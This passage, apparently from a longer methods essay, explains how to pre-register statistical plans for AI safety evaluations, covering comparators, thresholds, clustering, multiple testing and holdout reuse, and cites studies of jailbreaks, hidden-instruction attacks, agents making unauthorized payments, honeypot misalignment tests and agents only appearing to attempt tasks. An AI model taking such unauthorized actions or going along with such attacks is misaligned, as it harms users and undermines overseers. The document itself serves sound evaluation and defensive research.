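The model before safety training is a fair comparator for a claim about the whole training procedure but a poor one for a claim about the safety content, because extra training of any kind can change how a model uses tools. A comparator that isolates the effect of the content should start from the same model and be trained with the same amount of compute and data. The helpfulness-trained control in the study by Jagadeesh and colleagues serves this purpose.

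Liang and colleagues show how much an unequal budget can matter. After the check by other programs, their mutation method still led a single attempt by about 2 points, but it had nine candidate tests to choose from and the single attempt had three. When the researchers instead asked the model for fresh tests until they had nine candidates, this simple approach beat the mutation method by 6 to 19 points.

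In a further experiment, they gave the model feedback on which faults its earlier tests had caught, and compared this with a placebo. The placebo feedback had the same format and amount but scrambled which test had caught which fault. On the tasks set aside for evaluation, real feedback did 0.1 points better than the placebo with one model and 0.5 points worse with the other. A safety study could train its comparator on equally long answers to the same prompts, written without the safety lesson. Anthropic's advice data without the final rewrite came close to this, and it barely reduced misalignment.

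The plan should also specify how many training runs each side of the comparison gets. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found surprising variation in safety results after seemingly inconsequential changes to the fine-tuning setup.

### Checking that the model can do the task

A model that can't use a payment tool will never make a forbidden payment. Suppose a comparator gets far enough to use the tool in 800 of 1,000 runs and makes 80 forbidden payments. After training, the model gets that far in 400 of 1,000 runs and makes 40. The overall failure rate has halved, from 8% to 4%, but among runs in which the model could use the tool, it is still 10%. If a later version handles the tool better, forbidden payments may become more frequent again.

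One way to check for this is to give both models harmless tasks on the same shift, with the same tools, document lengths and languages, and count how many each completes. This is better than counting only the runs in which the model used the tool, because declining to use it is often the right response to a harmful request. The plan should also separate refusals from failed attempts, since a safety-trained model may simply refuse more often, as the one in OpenAI's study did.

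In *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) measured both harmful responses and task performance when inputs changed form but kept their meaning. Harmful responses often rose more sharply than task performance fell. One model that could do none of the changed tasks also gave no harmful responses.

Lack of ability can also make a model look dangerous. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on harmless tasks, including multiple-choice questions. Some models then answered safety prompts with a single letter, and the grader marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. One Qwen model's measured harmfulness rose from 27% to 49% after training on science questions, probably at least partly because of this grading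 error. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring how coherent the responses are.

Reporting accuracy beside harmfulness can change which model looks best. After ordinary fine-tuning on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B solved 68.5% of the problems and gave harmful responses to 6.9% of safety prompts. With a method designed to preserve safety, the least harmful version had a harm rate of 2.5% but solved only 49.7% of the problems. Another version had a harm rate of 3.2% and solved 67.8%. Most developers would prefer this version, despite its slightly higher harm rate. The accuracy figures come from mathematics problems, not harmless versions of the safety prompts, so they are only a partial check of the model's usefulness.

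### What counts as passing

A claim that training helped needs a superiority threshold, δ, which is the smallest reduction that counts. The team must also say whether the estimate has to reach δ or the whole confidence interval has to lie above it. Suppose δ is 5 points and the estimated reduction is 10, with an interval from 4 to 16. The claim passes under the first rule but fails under the second. The second rule is the right one for a claim that the reduction is *at least* 5 points, because the data are compatible with a reduction of only 4.

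A claim that safety was preserved needs a non-inferiority margin, the largest increase in failures that the team will tolerate. The claim passes if the upper end of the interval for r(T, S) − r(C, S) lies below the margin. The capability check can use the same kind of rule, for example that completion of harmless tasks may fall by no more than 3 points.

Failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that safety was preserved. Suppose a developer gives a safe model extra training in tool use and tests both versions on 50 requests. The old version fails 5 times and the new one 8 times. The difference is not significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 7 percentage points better to 19 points worse. Smaller tests are less likely to detect a difference, so a developer could claim to have preserved safety just by testing very little.

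In a later test of their feedback method, Liang and colleagues set ±2 points in advance as the smallest difference of interest. They would call real feedback superior to the placebo if the whole interval for the difference lay above +2, inferior if it lay below −2, and equivalent if it lay between the two. With one model, the difference was +1.99 points, with an interval from 0.08 to 3.88, which is significantly above zero but meets none of the three criteria. With the other model, the interval ran from −1.41 to 2.03 and missed equivalence by 0.03 points. They reported the question as unresolved. Without the preset rule, they could have presented the first result as a success and the second as proof of no effect.

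An absolute ceiling, the third kind of threshold, requires the upper end of the interval for r(T, S) to lie below a fixed rate, whatever the comparator does. It's the right kind for a deployment decision, but a low ceiling takes many trials. The calculation works as it did for random draws of tools. With no failures in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper bound *p* on the failure rate is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

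The approximation works because −ln 0.05 is about 3. A model with no failures in 300 trials could therefore still have a failure rate of 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. Trials that share a template provide less information than independent ones, so 300 variations on one scenario don't justify the 1% bound.

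Grader errors matter more at these low rates. If the grader catches 80% of failures, finding none in 300 trials gives an upper bound of about 1.25% on the failure rate. If it wrongly flags 1% of acceptable runs, a model that never fails will appear to fail about 30 times in 3,000 trials. A team with a low ceiling should therefore have people check every flagged run and a sample of the others.

### Average or worst shift

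Each of these thresholds can apply to the average across shifts or to each shift separately. In the earlier example with ten tools, unsafe calls fell by 5 points on average but rose by 7 points with the payments tool. That result would pass a rule requiring only that the estimated average fall by at least 4 points, but it would fail if the rule also limited the increase for any one tool to 2 points.

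The average can also hide bad responses within a single test. In *Beyond Average Safety* (2026), safety fine-tuning lowered a small Qwen model's average harm score from 0.430 to 0.350. But a second score, which appears to track the most harmful responses, rose from 0.707 to 0.738.

Worst-case rules are hard to satisfy because the worst of many noisy results will be bad by chance. Suppose training truly cuts failures by 5 points on each of 20 shifts, and each estimate is independent and has a standard error of 3 points. The chance that all 20 estimates show an improvement is only 38%. A rule that failures may not rise *significantly* on any shift is too easy to satisfy, because a team can pass by running small tests. A non-inferiority margin for each shift avoids both problems if the tests are large enough. If the team can't run tests that large on every shift, it can apply the margin only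 to the shifts where failures would do the most damage, as long as it names them beforehand.

### Tying the threshold to harm

Suppose an agent will handle 200,000 payment tasks a month, a forbidden payment costs $500 on average, and the company will accept losses of $50,000 a month. The company can then tolerate 100 forbidden payments a month, or 0.05% of tasks. Showing that the rate is below 0.05% would take about 6,000 independent trials without a forbidden payment.

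That calculation assumes that the test resembles ordinary use, but most safety tests are designed to tempt the model. If only 1% of real tasks are like the test and the rest never go wrong, the 100 tolerable failures fall among 2,000 tasks. The ceiling for the test is then 5%, and about 60 trials without a failure are enough. A developer may not know before deployment how often such temptations arise, and here their frequency changes the ceiling by a factor of 100. The plan should give the developer's estimate and the reasons for it, so that others can challenge them.

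To estimate expected losses, the scoring rule has to keep severe failures separate from mild ones. In Plaut's study, a score of 1 covers both a likely mild harm and a possible severe one, and severe harms include losses of more than $1,000, so an average safety score can't be converted into expected losses. Counting forbidden payments by size would make that possible.

A superiority threshold should be the smallest reduction that would change a decision. If the training makes the agent refuse some legitimate payments, δ could be the smallest drop in forbidden payments that would make up for the lost business. Choosing δ involves judgment, and a reader may consider it too lenient. But if the developer publishes the interval as well as the verdict, that reader can apply a stricter threshold to the same data.

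Some harms are so severe that a company could not accept even one. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion trials without a failure, more than any behavioral test can run. The developer would have to limit the damage instead, for example by capping the amount the tool can transfer or requiring a person to approve each payment. The test could then support a more modest claim about how often the model attempts a forbidden payment while those limits are in place.

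## Writing the analysis plan

An analysis plan specifies in advance which results a team will average, which runs it will discard and when it will stop testing. Without these rules, the team can reach different conclusions from the same transcripts, even if it has already chosen its shifts, metric, comparator and threshold.

| Entry | What a team could do without it |
|---|---|
| Primary outcome | Lead with whichever measure improved most |
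| Secondary outcomes | Promote a side result when the main one disappoints |
| Unit of analysis | Count repeated runs of one scenario as independent evidence |
| Sample size | Test too little to notice that safety got worse |
| Exclusions | Discard the models or scenarios that hurt the claim |
| Crashes and broken tests | Rerun bad results and keep good ones |
| Stopping rule | Stop as soon as the result looks good |
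| Decision rule | Call a mixed result a success |

### Outcomes, exclusions and stopping

In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) fixed most of these entries before their main tests. They trained small language models to give more useful confidence estimates for their answers, so that a system could hold back the doubtful ones. They named two measures of confidence as primary outcomes and accuracy as secondary. On a task of checking solutions to math problems, their smallest model ranked its answers by reliability better than a conventionally trained one, but was 2.7 percentage points less accurate. Without a named primary outcome, they could have presented this result as a success or a failure.

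A safety claim is easiest to judge with a single primary outcome, such as the average reduction in unauthorized actions. The team should report the secondary outcomes whatever the results, but can't use them to support the claim if the primary outcome doesn't.

Gao and colleagues also excluded any model whose written reasoning had collapsed, for example to fewer than five tokens on average. The rule removed one run of a competing method. A claim about a safety training recipe needs a stricter rule, because a recipe that ruins one model in four is worse than one that ruins none. The plan should keep every model that finishes training and use the capability check to identify those that stopped acting. It can exclude data affected by faults the model couldn't have caused, such as a server outage.

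Four times, a machine restart or similar fault interrupted a run, and Gao and colleagues repeated it with the same command and the same seed (the number that sets the random choices in training). Keeping the seed prevents a team from picking one that gives a better result, but Gao and colleagues note that training on their hardware is not exactly repeatable, so a rerun can still turn out differently. The plan should therefore allow reruns only for a logged technical cause.

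The plan needs a separate rule for scoring crashes and timeouts. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, gave agents 120 seconds per question and scored timeouts as wrong answers. That makes sense in a test of ability, but in a safety test, scoring a timeout as "no unauthorized action" would make a slow model look safe. Agents can also finish without really trying. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), about 21% of runs on three tasks failed a check for a genuine attempt. The plan should assign such runs to the capability check instead of counting them as successes.

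A stopping rule matters because each look at the data is another chance of a false positive. Suppose the training has no effect, and a team runs a two-sided test at the 5% level after every 100 scenarios, up to 500, stopping if the result is significant. The chance of a false positive is then about 14%. The same problem arises if a team trains three models and stops because it likes the result, but would otherwise have trained two more.

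The team should base the sample size on the smallest effect it needs to detect. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that about 3,700 prompts per model are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in harmful responses from 1% to 0.5%. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is 23%. Both figures assume that every prompt is an independent trial, which is rarely true.

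### What counts as one trial

Kaur gives an example from the model card for Claude 2. Anthropic tested the model on 328 prompts, sampled five responses to each, and reported that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal in four cases. These cases are prompts, but users receive responses, and readers can't work out what share of the 1,640 responses were harmful. In one of the four, about half of the sampled responses went wrong, so the five responses to a prompt were clearly not independent.

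Kaur points out that an expert who attacks a model by hand with a hundred probes, each based on the last reply, has carried out one trial, not a hundred. A second trial would start from scratch, with a different operator or seed.

An agent's results vary between repeated samples of a scenario, between scenarios within a shift, and between training runs. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance from the first two sources that lies between scenarios rather than between samples of the same scenario. The ICC is 1 if an agent always fails in some scenarios and never in others, and 0 if its failure rate is the same in every scenario.

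The design effect is the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC,

where m is the number of trials per scenario. Dividing the total number of trials by the design effect gives the effective number of trials. The formula assumes equal numbers of trials per scenario, and the average number works reasonably well if they differ. As *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the idea comes from survey research, and confidence intervals widen by the square root of the design effect.

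Suppose a developer runs 300 trials, 30 in each of 10 scenarios, with an ICC of 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.3 = 9.7, so the 300 trials provide about as much information as 31 independent ones. If the agent never fails, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is near 10%, compared with 1% for 300 independent trials.

This bound is an approximation. Kaur warns that the design effect describes variance, and recommends instead a beta-binomial model, in which each scenario has its own failure rate drawn from a common distribution. The table gives both bounds for zero failures in these 300 trials.

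| Assumed ICC | Design effect | Effective trials | Upper bound, shortcut | Upper bound, beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 77 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.7 | 31 | 9.2% | 4.5% |
| 0.6 | 18.4 | 16 | 16.8% | 9.3% |

The two methods differ by about a factor of two, so the plan must name one. The plan must also state the ICC, which can't be estimated from data with no failures because those data have no variance. A developer who chose the ICC after seeing no failures could report a bound of 2% or 9% from the same data.

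Development tests are the best source for the assumed intraclass correlation (ICC). Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents up to 64 times per question and found ICCs from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of questions that call for reasoning and tools. These figures concern correct answers, and unauthorized actions may cluster differently. Even within one dataset, the effective sample size depends on the statistic being estimated. In *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), the same 1,000 observations were equivalent to about 217 independent ones for estimating a median and 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. An ICC for average safety scores is therefore a poor guide to how severe failures cluster.

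More trials in the same scenarios soon stop helping. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives that, with an ICC of 0.3, repeated trials in one scenario can never provide more information than 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent trials. Ten scenarios can provide the equivalent of at most 33 independent trials, and the developer already has the equivalent of 31. Running 300 different scenarios once each would provide 300. Mustahsan and colleagues find that when differences between tasks account for most of the variance, running 100 tasks 4 times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each, though both use 400 trials.

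Clustering can change whether a result is significant even when the ICC is small. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in notes that an agent keeps for itself, includes 360 runs based on 36 facts, with an ICC of 0.077. Treating the runs as independent gave a difference 1.99 standard errors from zero, just past the usual cut-off for significance. Correcting for the design effect of 1.69 gave a 95% interval of −0.03 to 0.23, which includes zero. According to the study, the design effect is a rule of thumb and a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole facts at random and recalculates the result, is preferable.

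Comparisons between two models are a partial exception, because differences in difficulty largely cancel out if both models face the same scenarios. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models mention individual people, clustering cut 2,400 answers to an effective sample of 407 for comparisons between groups of prompts, but it made estimates more precise for comparisons between models that had answered the same prompts. A safety team should therefore calculate the reduction within each scenario and then average over scenarios.

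### Why one training run is not enough

Error bars over samples or scenarios don't show how much the result would change if the team repeated the training. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned models on the same data with the same settings and changed only the seed. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score could be 0.73 or 0.82.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured this variation in 150 models with a billion parameters each. They pretrained three base models on each of 25 datasets, then ran the same safety training twice on each base model. They then counted how often each model failed to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. The pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variance between models and the particular base model for 32%. The remaining 19% came from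 the safety training seed, which changed only the order of the examples.

Estimating the average for a pretraining dataset from a single model gave a standard error of 3.44 percentage points. Using three base models reduced it to 1.99 points. Larger models may vary less, but a developer can't assume so without testing. A difference of 3 points between one safety-trained model and one comparator could easily be due to chance, even with enough trials to measure it exactly.

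Researchers usually skip repeated training because of its cost. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) explains that most of its results use a single model because running more test episodes is cheap compared with retraining. For *SHARD* (2026), a study of safe and helpful responses, retraining every model from several seeds was too expensive, so the researchers sampled five sets of answers from trained models instead. They acknowledge that this measures only the randomness of the answers.

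Two or three training runs can show that results vary, but not by how much. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), two runs scored near 76 and a third scored 68.7. A team with only the first two would have thought its recipe very stable. Even with all three, the estimated standard deviation between runs was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

To include this variation, the team can pair each safety-trained model with a comparator trained from the same seed, and treat each pair as one observation. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest true effect that a two-sided test at the 5% level will detect 80% of the time:

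smallest detectable effect = (t₀.₉₇₅ + t₀.₈₀) × s / √n,

where n is the number of paired differences, s is their standard deviation, and the two t values come from the t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. If s is 4 points, three pairs of training runs can detect a reduction of about 12 points, five pairs about 7 points, and ten pairs about 4 points. The study applied the formula after its experiment. A team that uses it beforehand needs an estimate of s from development runs.

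The standard error should also allow for the choice of scenarios. With R pairs of training runs, all tested on the same K scenarios, a simple estimate is

SE = √(s²_run / R + s²_scenario / K).

Here s_run is the standard deviation of the R reductions, one per pair of runs, and s_scenario is the standard deviation of the K reductions, one per scenario. Both terms include some of the same sampling noise, so the result is somewhat too large. Adding scenarios shrinks only the second term.

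Gao and colleagues trained each version of their models three times. For their main tests, they resampled only the questions, but they also calculated an interval by resampling both seeds and questions. They point out where this interval includes zero even though the main test was significant.

### Handling several shifts

Suppose a developer tests whether its training reduces unauthorized actions with five kinds of tool, ordered from nearest to farthest from the training data, and gets the following one-sided p-values.

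| Tool | p-value |
|---|---|
| Web retrieval | 0.004 |
| Calendar | 0.012 |
| Messaging | 0.030 |
| Payments | 0.200 |
| Delegation to other agents | 0.008 |

One option is to test only the average reduction. If the five estimates have equal standard errors and each pair has a correlation of 0.5, the p-value for the average is about 0.005. The developer can then claim that training helped on average across these tools, but not that it helped with any particular one.

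The developer could instead require all five tools to pass at the 5% level. This needs no correction for multiple tests, because if training fails to help with even one tool, that tool has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the false claim has at most a 5% chance of being accepted. Here the payments tool fails its test, so the developer can't claim that training helps with *every* tool. As with any worst-case rule, the claim can fail by chance even if training helps with every tool.

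Holm's correction lets the developer name the tools where training worked, while keeping the chance of wrongly naming any tool at 5% or less. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Retrieval passes (0.004 against 0.010), as do delegation (0.008 against 0.0125) and the calendar (0.012 against 0.0167). Messaging fails (0.030 against 0.025), so the procedure stops there and payments fails too.

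The developer also has to specify in the plan which tests are grouped together. Gao and colleagues listed their groups beforehand, with 12 tests in the central one. If the developer put the three nearest tools in one group and the other two in another, messaging would also pass under Holm's correction. The chance of falsely naming a tool would then be 5% in each group instead of 5% overall.

False-discovery-rate control, usually by the Benjamini–Hochberg method, is more lenient. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and passes every one up to the last that is no larger than its rank times 0.05/5. Messaging ranks fourth and passes because its p-value of 0.030 is below 0.040, so the developer can list four tools. The method keeps the average share of false entries in such lists to at most 5%, but it doesn't guarantee that any one tool belongs on the list.

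That suits a broad survey such as Jagadeesh and colleagues', where a 5% rate would mean that, on average, one or two of the 33 significant differences were false. Like their error bars, the correction doesn't account for chance variation between training runs.

Testing in a fixed order best fits claims about how far training generalizes. The developer tests the nearest tool first at the full 5% level, moves to the next only if it passes, and stops at the first failure. Retrieval, the calendar and messaging pass but payments fail, so the developer can't claim success on delegation, despite its p-value of 0.008. The chance of any false claim stays at 5%, because the developer can make one only by wrongly passing the first tool in the order for which training doesn't work. The developer must rank the tools before seeing the results, since moving payments to the end afterwards would raise the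 number of successes from three to four.

| Method | Result | What the developer may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Passes | Training helps on average across the five |
| Every tool must pass | Fails | Nothing about all five |
| Holm | Retrieval, calendar, delegation | Training helps with each of these |
| False-discovery rate | Retrieval, calendar, messaging, delegation | Most of this list is probably right |
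| Fixed order | Retrieval, calendar, messaging | Training helps as far out as messaging |

For a general claim about agents, the average is a reasonable primary outcome if the plan adds a separate condition for the tool that could do the most harm. As a secondary outcome, the fixed order can then show how far beyond the training data the benefit extends.

### Turning results into a verdict

A plan that allows only the verdicts "supported" and "not supported" forces a team to misreport some results. Gao and colleagues used three verdicts for their central comparison, which covered four models. They would call their method supported if it won on both primary measures for at least three models and didn't lose on either measure for any model. They would call it refuted if, for at least three models, it won on neither measure. They would call any other result inconclusive.

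Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, used a separate category for invalid tests. They studied how small language models learn and lose grammatical rules, such as using "she" after a girl's name, and recorded 42 predictions beforehand; 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 were "unscoreable". In one experiment, they edited the training text at three strengths to make the model lose the rule. At the middle strength, all three models lost it, as predicted, but the edit also damaged unrelated skills in two of them, so Li and Sreedhar didn't count this as a success. They also counted a prediction that missed its threshold by 0.008 as a failure.

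Safety tests need similar validity checks. If the comparator takes unauthorized actions in only 3% of scenarios, no training can lower the rate by 5 points, so the test can't provide evidence for or against a claimed 5-point reduction. The check should depend only on the comparator or the test environment, since a team could otherwise use it to discard bad results.

### A complete plan

The following plan is for an invented claim: *chat-based safety training reduces unauthorized actions by agents*.

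| Entry | What the team fixes |
|---|---|
| Training and its distribution | Fine-tuning one 8-billion-parameter model on 20,000 English chats in which the assistant respects limits set by the user; no tools |
| Comparator | The same model fine-tuned on ordinary answers of equal length to the same 20,000 prompts |
| Shifts | Web retrieval, calendar, messaging, payments and delegation, ranked in that order by judges who saw no results |
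| Behavior and metric | Share of scenarios in which the agent attempts an action outside its written authorization, scored by a named grader; people check a blind sample from both kinds of model |
| Training runs | Ten safety-trained models and ten comparators, paired by seed |
| Scenarios | 100 per tool, each from its own template; one trial per scenario for each model, or 10,000 trials |
| Primary outcome | Reduction in unauthorized actions, averaged equally over the five tools; threshold of 5 points |
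| Payments condition | Unauthorized payments may rise by less than 2 points |
| Capability condition | Completion of 500 harmless tasks may fall by less than 3 points |
| Secondary outcomes | Reduction for each tool, tested against zero in the fixed order at the 5% level; refusal rates |
| Exclusions | None among models that finish training |
| Crashes | Repeat a crashed trial once with the same seed; after a second crash, drop the scenario for all 20 models |
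| Validity checks | The comparators' average rate is at least 10%, and no tool loses more than 10 scenarios |
| Stopping rule | Nobody calculates a rate until all 20 models have finished every scenario |
| Intervals | 90% intervals from the standard error above, using the t distribution with 9 degrees of freedom |

Each end of a 90% interval is a one-sided 95% bound. The decision rule compares the intervals with the three limits:

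- **Supported:** all three intervals lie entirely on the right side of their limits.
- **Not supported:** at least one interval lies entirely on the wrong side.
- **Inconclusive:** any other result, or a failed validity check.

The team chose the sample sizes using estimates from development tests. If the reductions have a standard deviation of 4 points between pairs of training runs and 30 points between scenarios, the standard error of the average is √(4²/10 + 30²/500), or 1.84 points. The interval extends 3.4 points to each side of the estimate, so the estimated reduction must be more than 8.4 points for the whole interval to lie above the threshold of 5. If the true reduction is 10 points, the team has about an 80% chance of getting an estimate that high. All 20 models start from the same base model, so the verdict applies only to that base model.

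Here are three possible outcomes, in percentage points, with intervals in parentheses. All three pass the validity checks.

| Measure | Limit | First outcome | Second outcome | Third outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reduction | Above 5 | 11.0 (7.6 to 14.4) | 1.5 (−1.9 to 4.9) | 10.5 (7.1 to 13.9) |
| Reduction for payments | Above −2 | 8.0 (1.2 to 14.8) | 3.0 (−3.8 to 9.8) | −4.0 (−10.8 to 2.8) |
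| Fall in harmless tasks completed | Below 3 | 1.0 (−0.7 to 2.7) | 0.5 (−1.2 to 2.2) | 0.8 (−0.9 to 2.5) |
| Verdict | | Supported | Not supported | Inconclusive |

In the first outcome, every interval clears its limit, so the team can claim an average reduction of at least 5 points for this recipe, base model and set of tools.

In the second case, the whole interval for the average lies below 5 points. The data are consistent with a reduction of 4 points, so the training may still help a little, but the team claimed a larger reduction. A large improvement in chat would not change this conclusion.

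The third outcome is mixed. The average reduction is almost as large as in the first, and the claim would have counted as supported under a plan based on the average alone. But unauthorized payments rose by an estimated 4 points. The true change could be anywhere from a fall of almost 3 points to a rise of almost 11, so the data don't show whether payments stayed within their limit.

Suppose the reductions for the other four tools were 14 points for retrieval, 15 for the calendar, 13 for messaging and 14.5 for delegation, each plus or minus 6.8 points. In the fixed-order test, the first three tools pass and testing stops at payments. The team can report that training helped with retrieval, the calendar and messaging, but that the claim as a whole is inconclusive because of payments. It should also publish the delegation figure as an exploratory result.

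The payments interval is wide mainly because the test used only 100 payment scenarios. Testing the same 20 models on 400 new ones would narrow it from ±6.8 points to about ±4. The team would have to write a new plan for that test and report both results, because adding scenarios to the first test until payments passed would break the stopping rule.

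## Keeping the held-out test from becoming a tuning target

When a test fails or is inconclusive, the team will usually change the training and test again. If the team reuses the same scenarios, they become a development test, even though none of them has entered the training data.

### How a test shapes a model that never trains on it

Suppose a developer trains a model on chats and keeps 200 payment scenarios out of the training data. The first version makes a forbidden payment in 40 of them. The developer reads the transcripts, notices that the agent overlooks spending limits in attached files, and adds chats about attachments to the training data. The next version fails in 28 scenarios. A variant with longer answers fails in 33, so the developer drops it. Another variant fails in 22, so the developer builds on it. After ten rounds, the model fails in 8.

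Training used no payment data, but changes were kept or dropped based on their payment test results. The improvement could have several causes, and results from the same 200 scenarios can't be used to distinguish them.

| What the rounds of tuning picked up | New payment scenarios | A tool nobody has tested |
|---|---|---|
| Luck in the scores | Gain disappears | Gain disappears |
| Quirks of the 200 scenarios | Gain mostly disappears | Gain disappears |
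| How to behave with payments | Gain remains | Gain mostly disappears |
| Respect for authorization in general | Gain remains | Gain remains |

Kutasov and colleagues describe a loop of this kind as Anthropic's standard process. The team forms a hypothesis about the cause of a failure, tests it, iterates on solutions "that will generalize well to a held out eval", and then applies the best ones to a large training run. They call the honeypots held out because the scenarios are unlike the training data, but they also used the honeypots to choose between versions.

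The low misalignment rate on such a test is still evidence of transfer, because training on advice had to change how the model acts in a honeypot before anyone could select a version for that change. The drop is also too large for lucky selection to explain. But the test gives little evidence of how well the recipe would work on a failure that nobody had iterated on.

### The theory of repeated looks

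Blum and Hardt (2015) show in *The Ladder* how much a contestant can gain from scores alone. In a competition with hidden yes-or-no answers, the contestant submits random guesses many times, keeps every submission that scores above 50%, then submits their majority vote. Each kept submission agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages.

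With 500 hidden answers, a contestant who combines the random submissions that scored well can reach a final score of about 60% after 100 submissions and 69% after 400, but would still get 50% on new questions. Picking the single best of 400 random submissions would give only about 57%. In general, for *k* submissions and *n* test examples, the error from picking the best of a fixed set grows roughly with √(log k / n), while an attack that builds on earlier scores can raise it to about √(k / n). Developers of safety training also combine changes that each did well on the same test, though their changes aren't random guesses.

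The Ladder is Blum and Hardt's rule for publishing scores. If a submission beats the best score so far by more than a fixed step, the rule publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it repeats the old best score. This keeps contestants from tuning their submissions to small differences in score, which are mostly noise. Blum and Hardt prove that, for k submissions and n test examples, the published best score stays within an error of order (log(kn) / n)^(1/3) of the true best score, however contestants use the earlier scores.

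Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) take a different approach in *The reusable holdout*. Their algorithm stands between the analyst and the test data:

1. The analyst asks for a quantity, such as a model's error rate, and the algorithm computes it on both the training set and the holdout set.
2. If the two values differ by less than a threshold, which is itself slightly randomized, the algorithm returns the training value.
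3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout value plus random noise, and takes one unit from a budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

In the second step, the analyst learns only that the training value was about right. In the third, noise hides the contribution of any single example. The idea comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without revealing any one person's record. An analyst who can learn almost nothing about individual examples can't tune a model to their quirks. Only answers that reveal overfitting use up the budget, so the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set.

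Dwork and colleagues compared an ordinary holdout set with the reusable holdout on data with random labels, where no model can be expected to exceed 50% accuracy on new data. An analyst who used the ordinary holdout set to select variables measured an accuracy above 60%. With the reusable holdout, measured accuracy stayed close to 50%.

Neither method transfers easily to safety tests, because the guarantees need large samples. With 50 submissions, the Ladder's error bound is about 7 percentage points for 50,000 test examples but 36 points for 200, even without its constant factor. A 36-point bound is too loose to be a useful guarantee, although actual errors are usually much smaller than the bound.

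The reusable holdout also assumes that the training and holdout sets come from the same population. If the training set consists of chats and the holdout set of payment tasks, the two failure rates will differ for almost every model, and the budget will soon run out. A team could instead split the payment scenarios at random, tune on one half, and query the other half only through the algorithm. That would protect its estimate for payments from overfitting, but payments would still not be a held-out shift, because the team would have tuned on them.

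### Why image classifiers overfitted less than expected

By the late 2010s, researchers had been comparing image classifiers on the same public test sets for years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined whether this reuse had tuned classifiers to those test sets. They built new test sets for the standard CIFAR-10 and ImageNet collections, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran existing models on them.

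Accuracy on the new test sets was 3 to 15 percentage points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet. But models that did better on the old test sets also did better on the new ones, if anything by a wider margin. If much of the progress had come from tuning to the old test sets, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images rather than to test-set reuse.

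In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) studied more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a website where contestants see their scores on one part of the test data while the organizers keep another part for the final ranking. Contestants who tune to the visible part should do worse on the hidden part, but the study similarly found little evidence of substantial overfitting. One likely reason is that good models tend to make the same mistakes, so the differences between their scores are less noisy and picking the top scorer causes less overfitting.

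This is strong evidence that worst-case theory overstates the danger in ordinary use, but it is less reassuring for safety tests, partly because they are much smaller. Suppose a developer picks the best-scoring of 50 versions that all have a true failure rate of 10%. If their errors are independent, the winner will look about 0.3 points better than it is on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, but 4.8 points better on 200 scenarios. Versions of one model will often fail in the same scenarios, which reduces the bias in both cases.

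Safety researchers also read the transcripts, which give them far more information than a score, and write training data to fix the problems they find. The new ImageNet images were the same kind as the old ones, so they could reveal tuning to particular images but not tuning that helps on only one kind of test.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that would stop a small model from obeying instructions hidden in the text it processes. When the agents' only target was one benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, with the negative figure meaning that the model got worse.

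They repeated this with jailbreaks, using three teams of eight agents, each team with its own benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on the benchmark it was tuned for. But the winning methods were no better on average than the untrained model on benchmarks their teams hadn't used. The agents never saw a test example, and the improvement would probably have held up on fresh examples from the same benchmark, because the methods relied on real patterns in that benchmark that were useless elsewhere.

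The ImageNet result also shows that even a careful copy of a test can be more than ten points harder. A team that writes a new batch of scenarios should therefore run both the safety-trained model and the comparator on it, and never compare the safety-trained model's score on the new batch with the comparator's score on the old one.

### Choosing the final version without the held-out test

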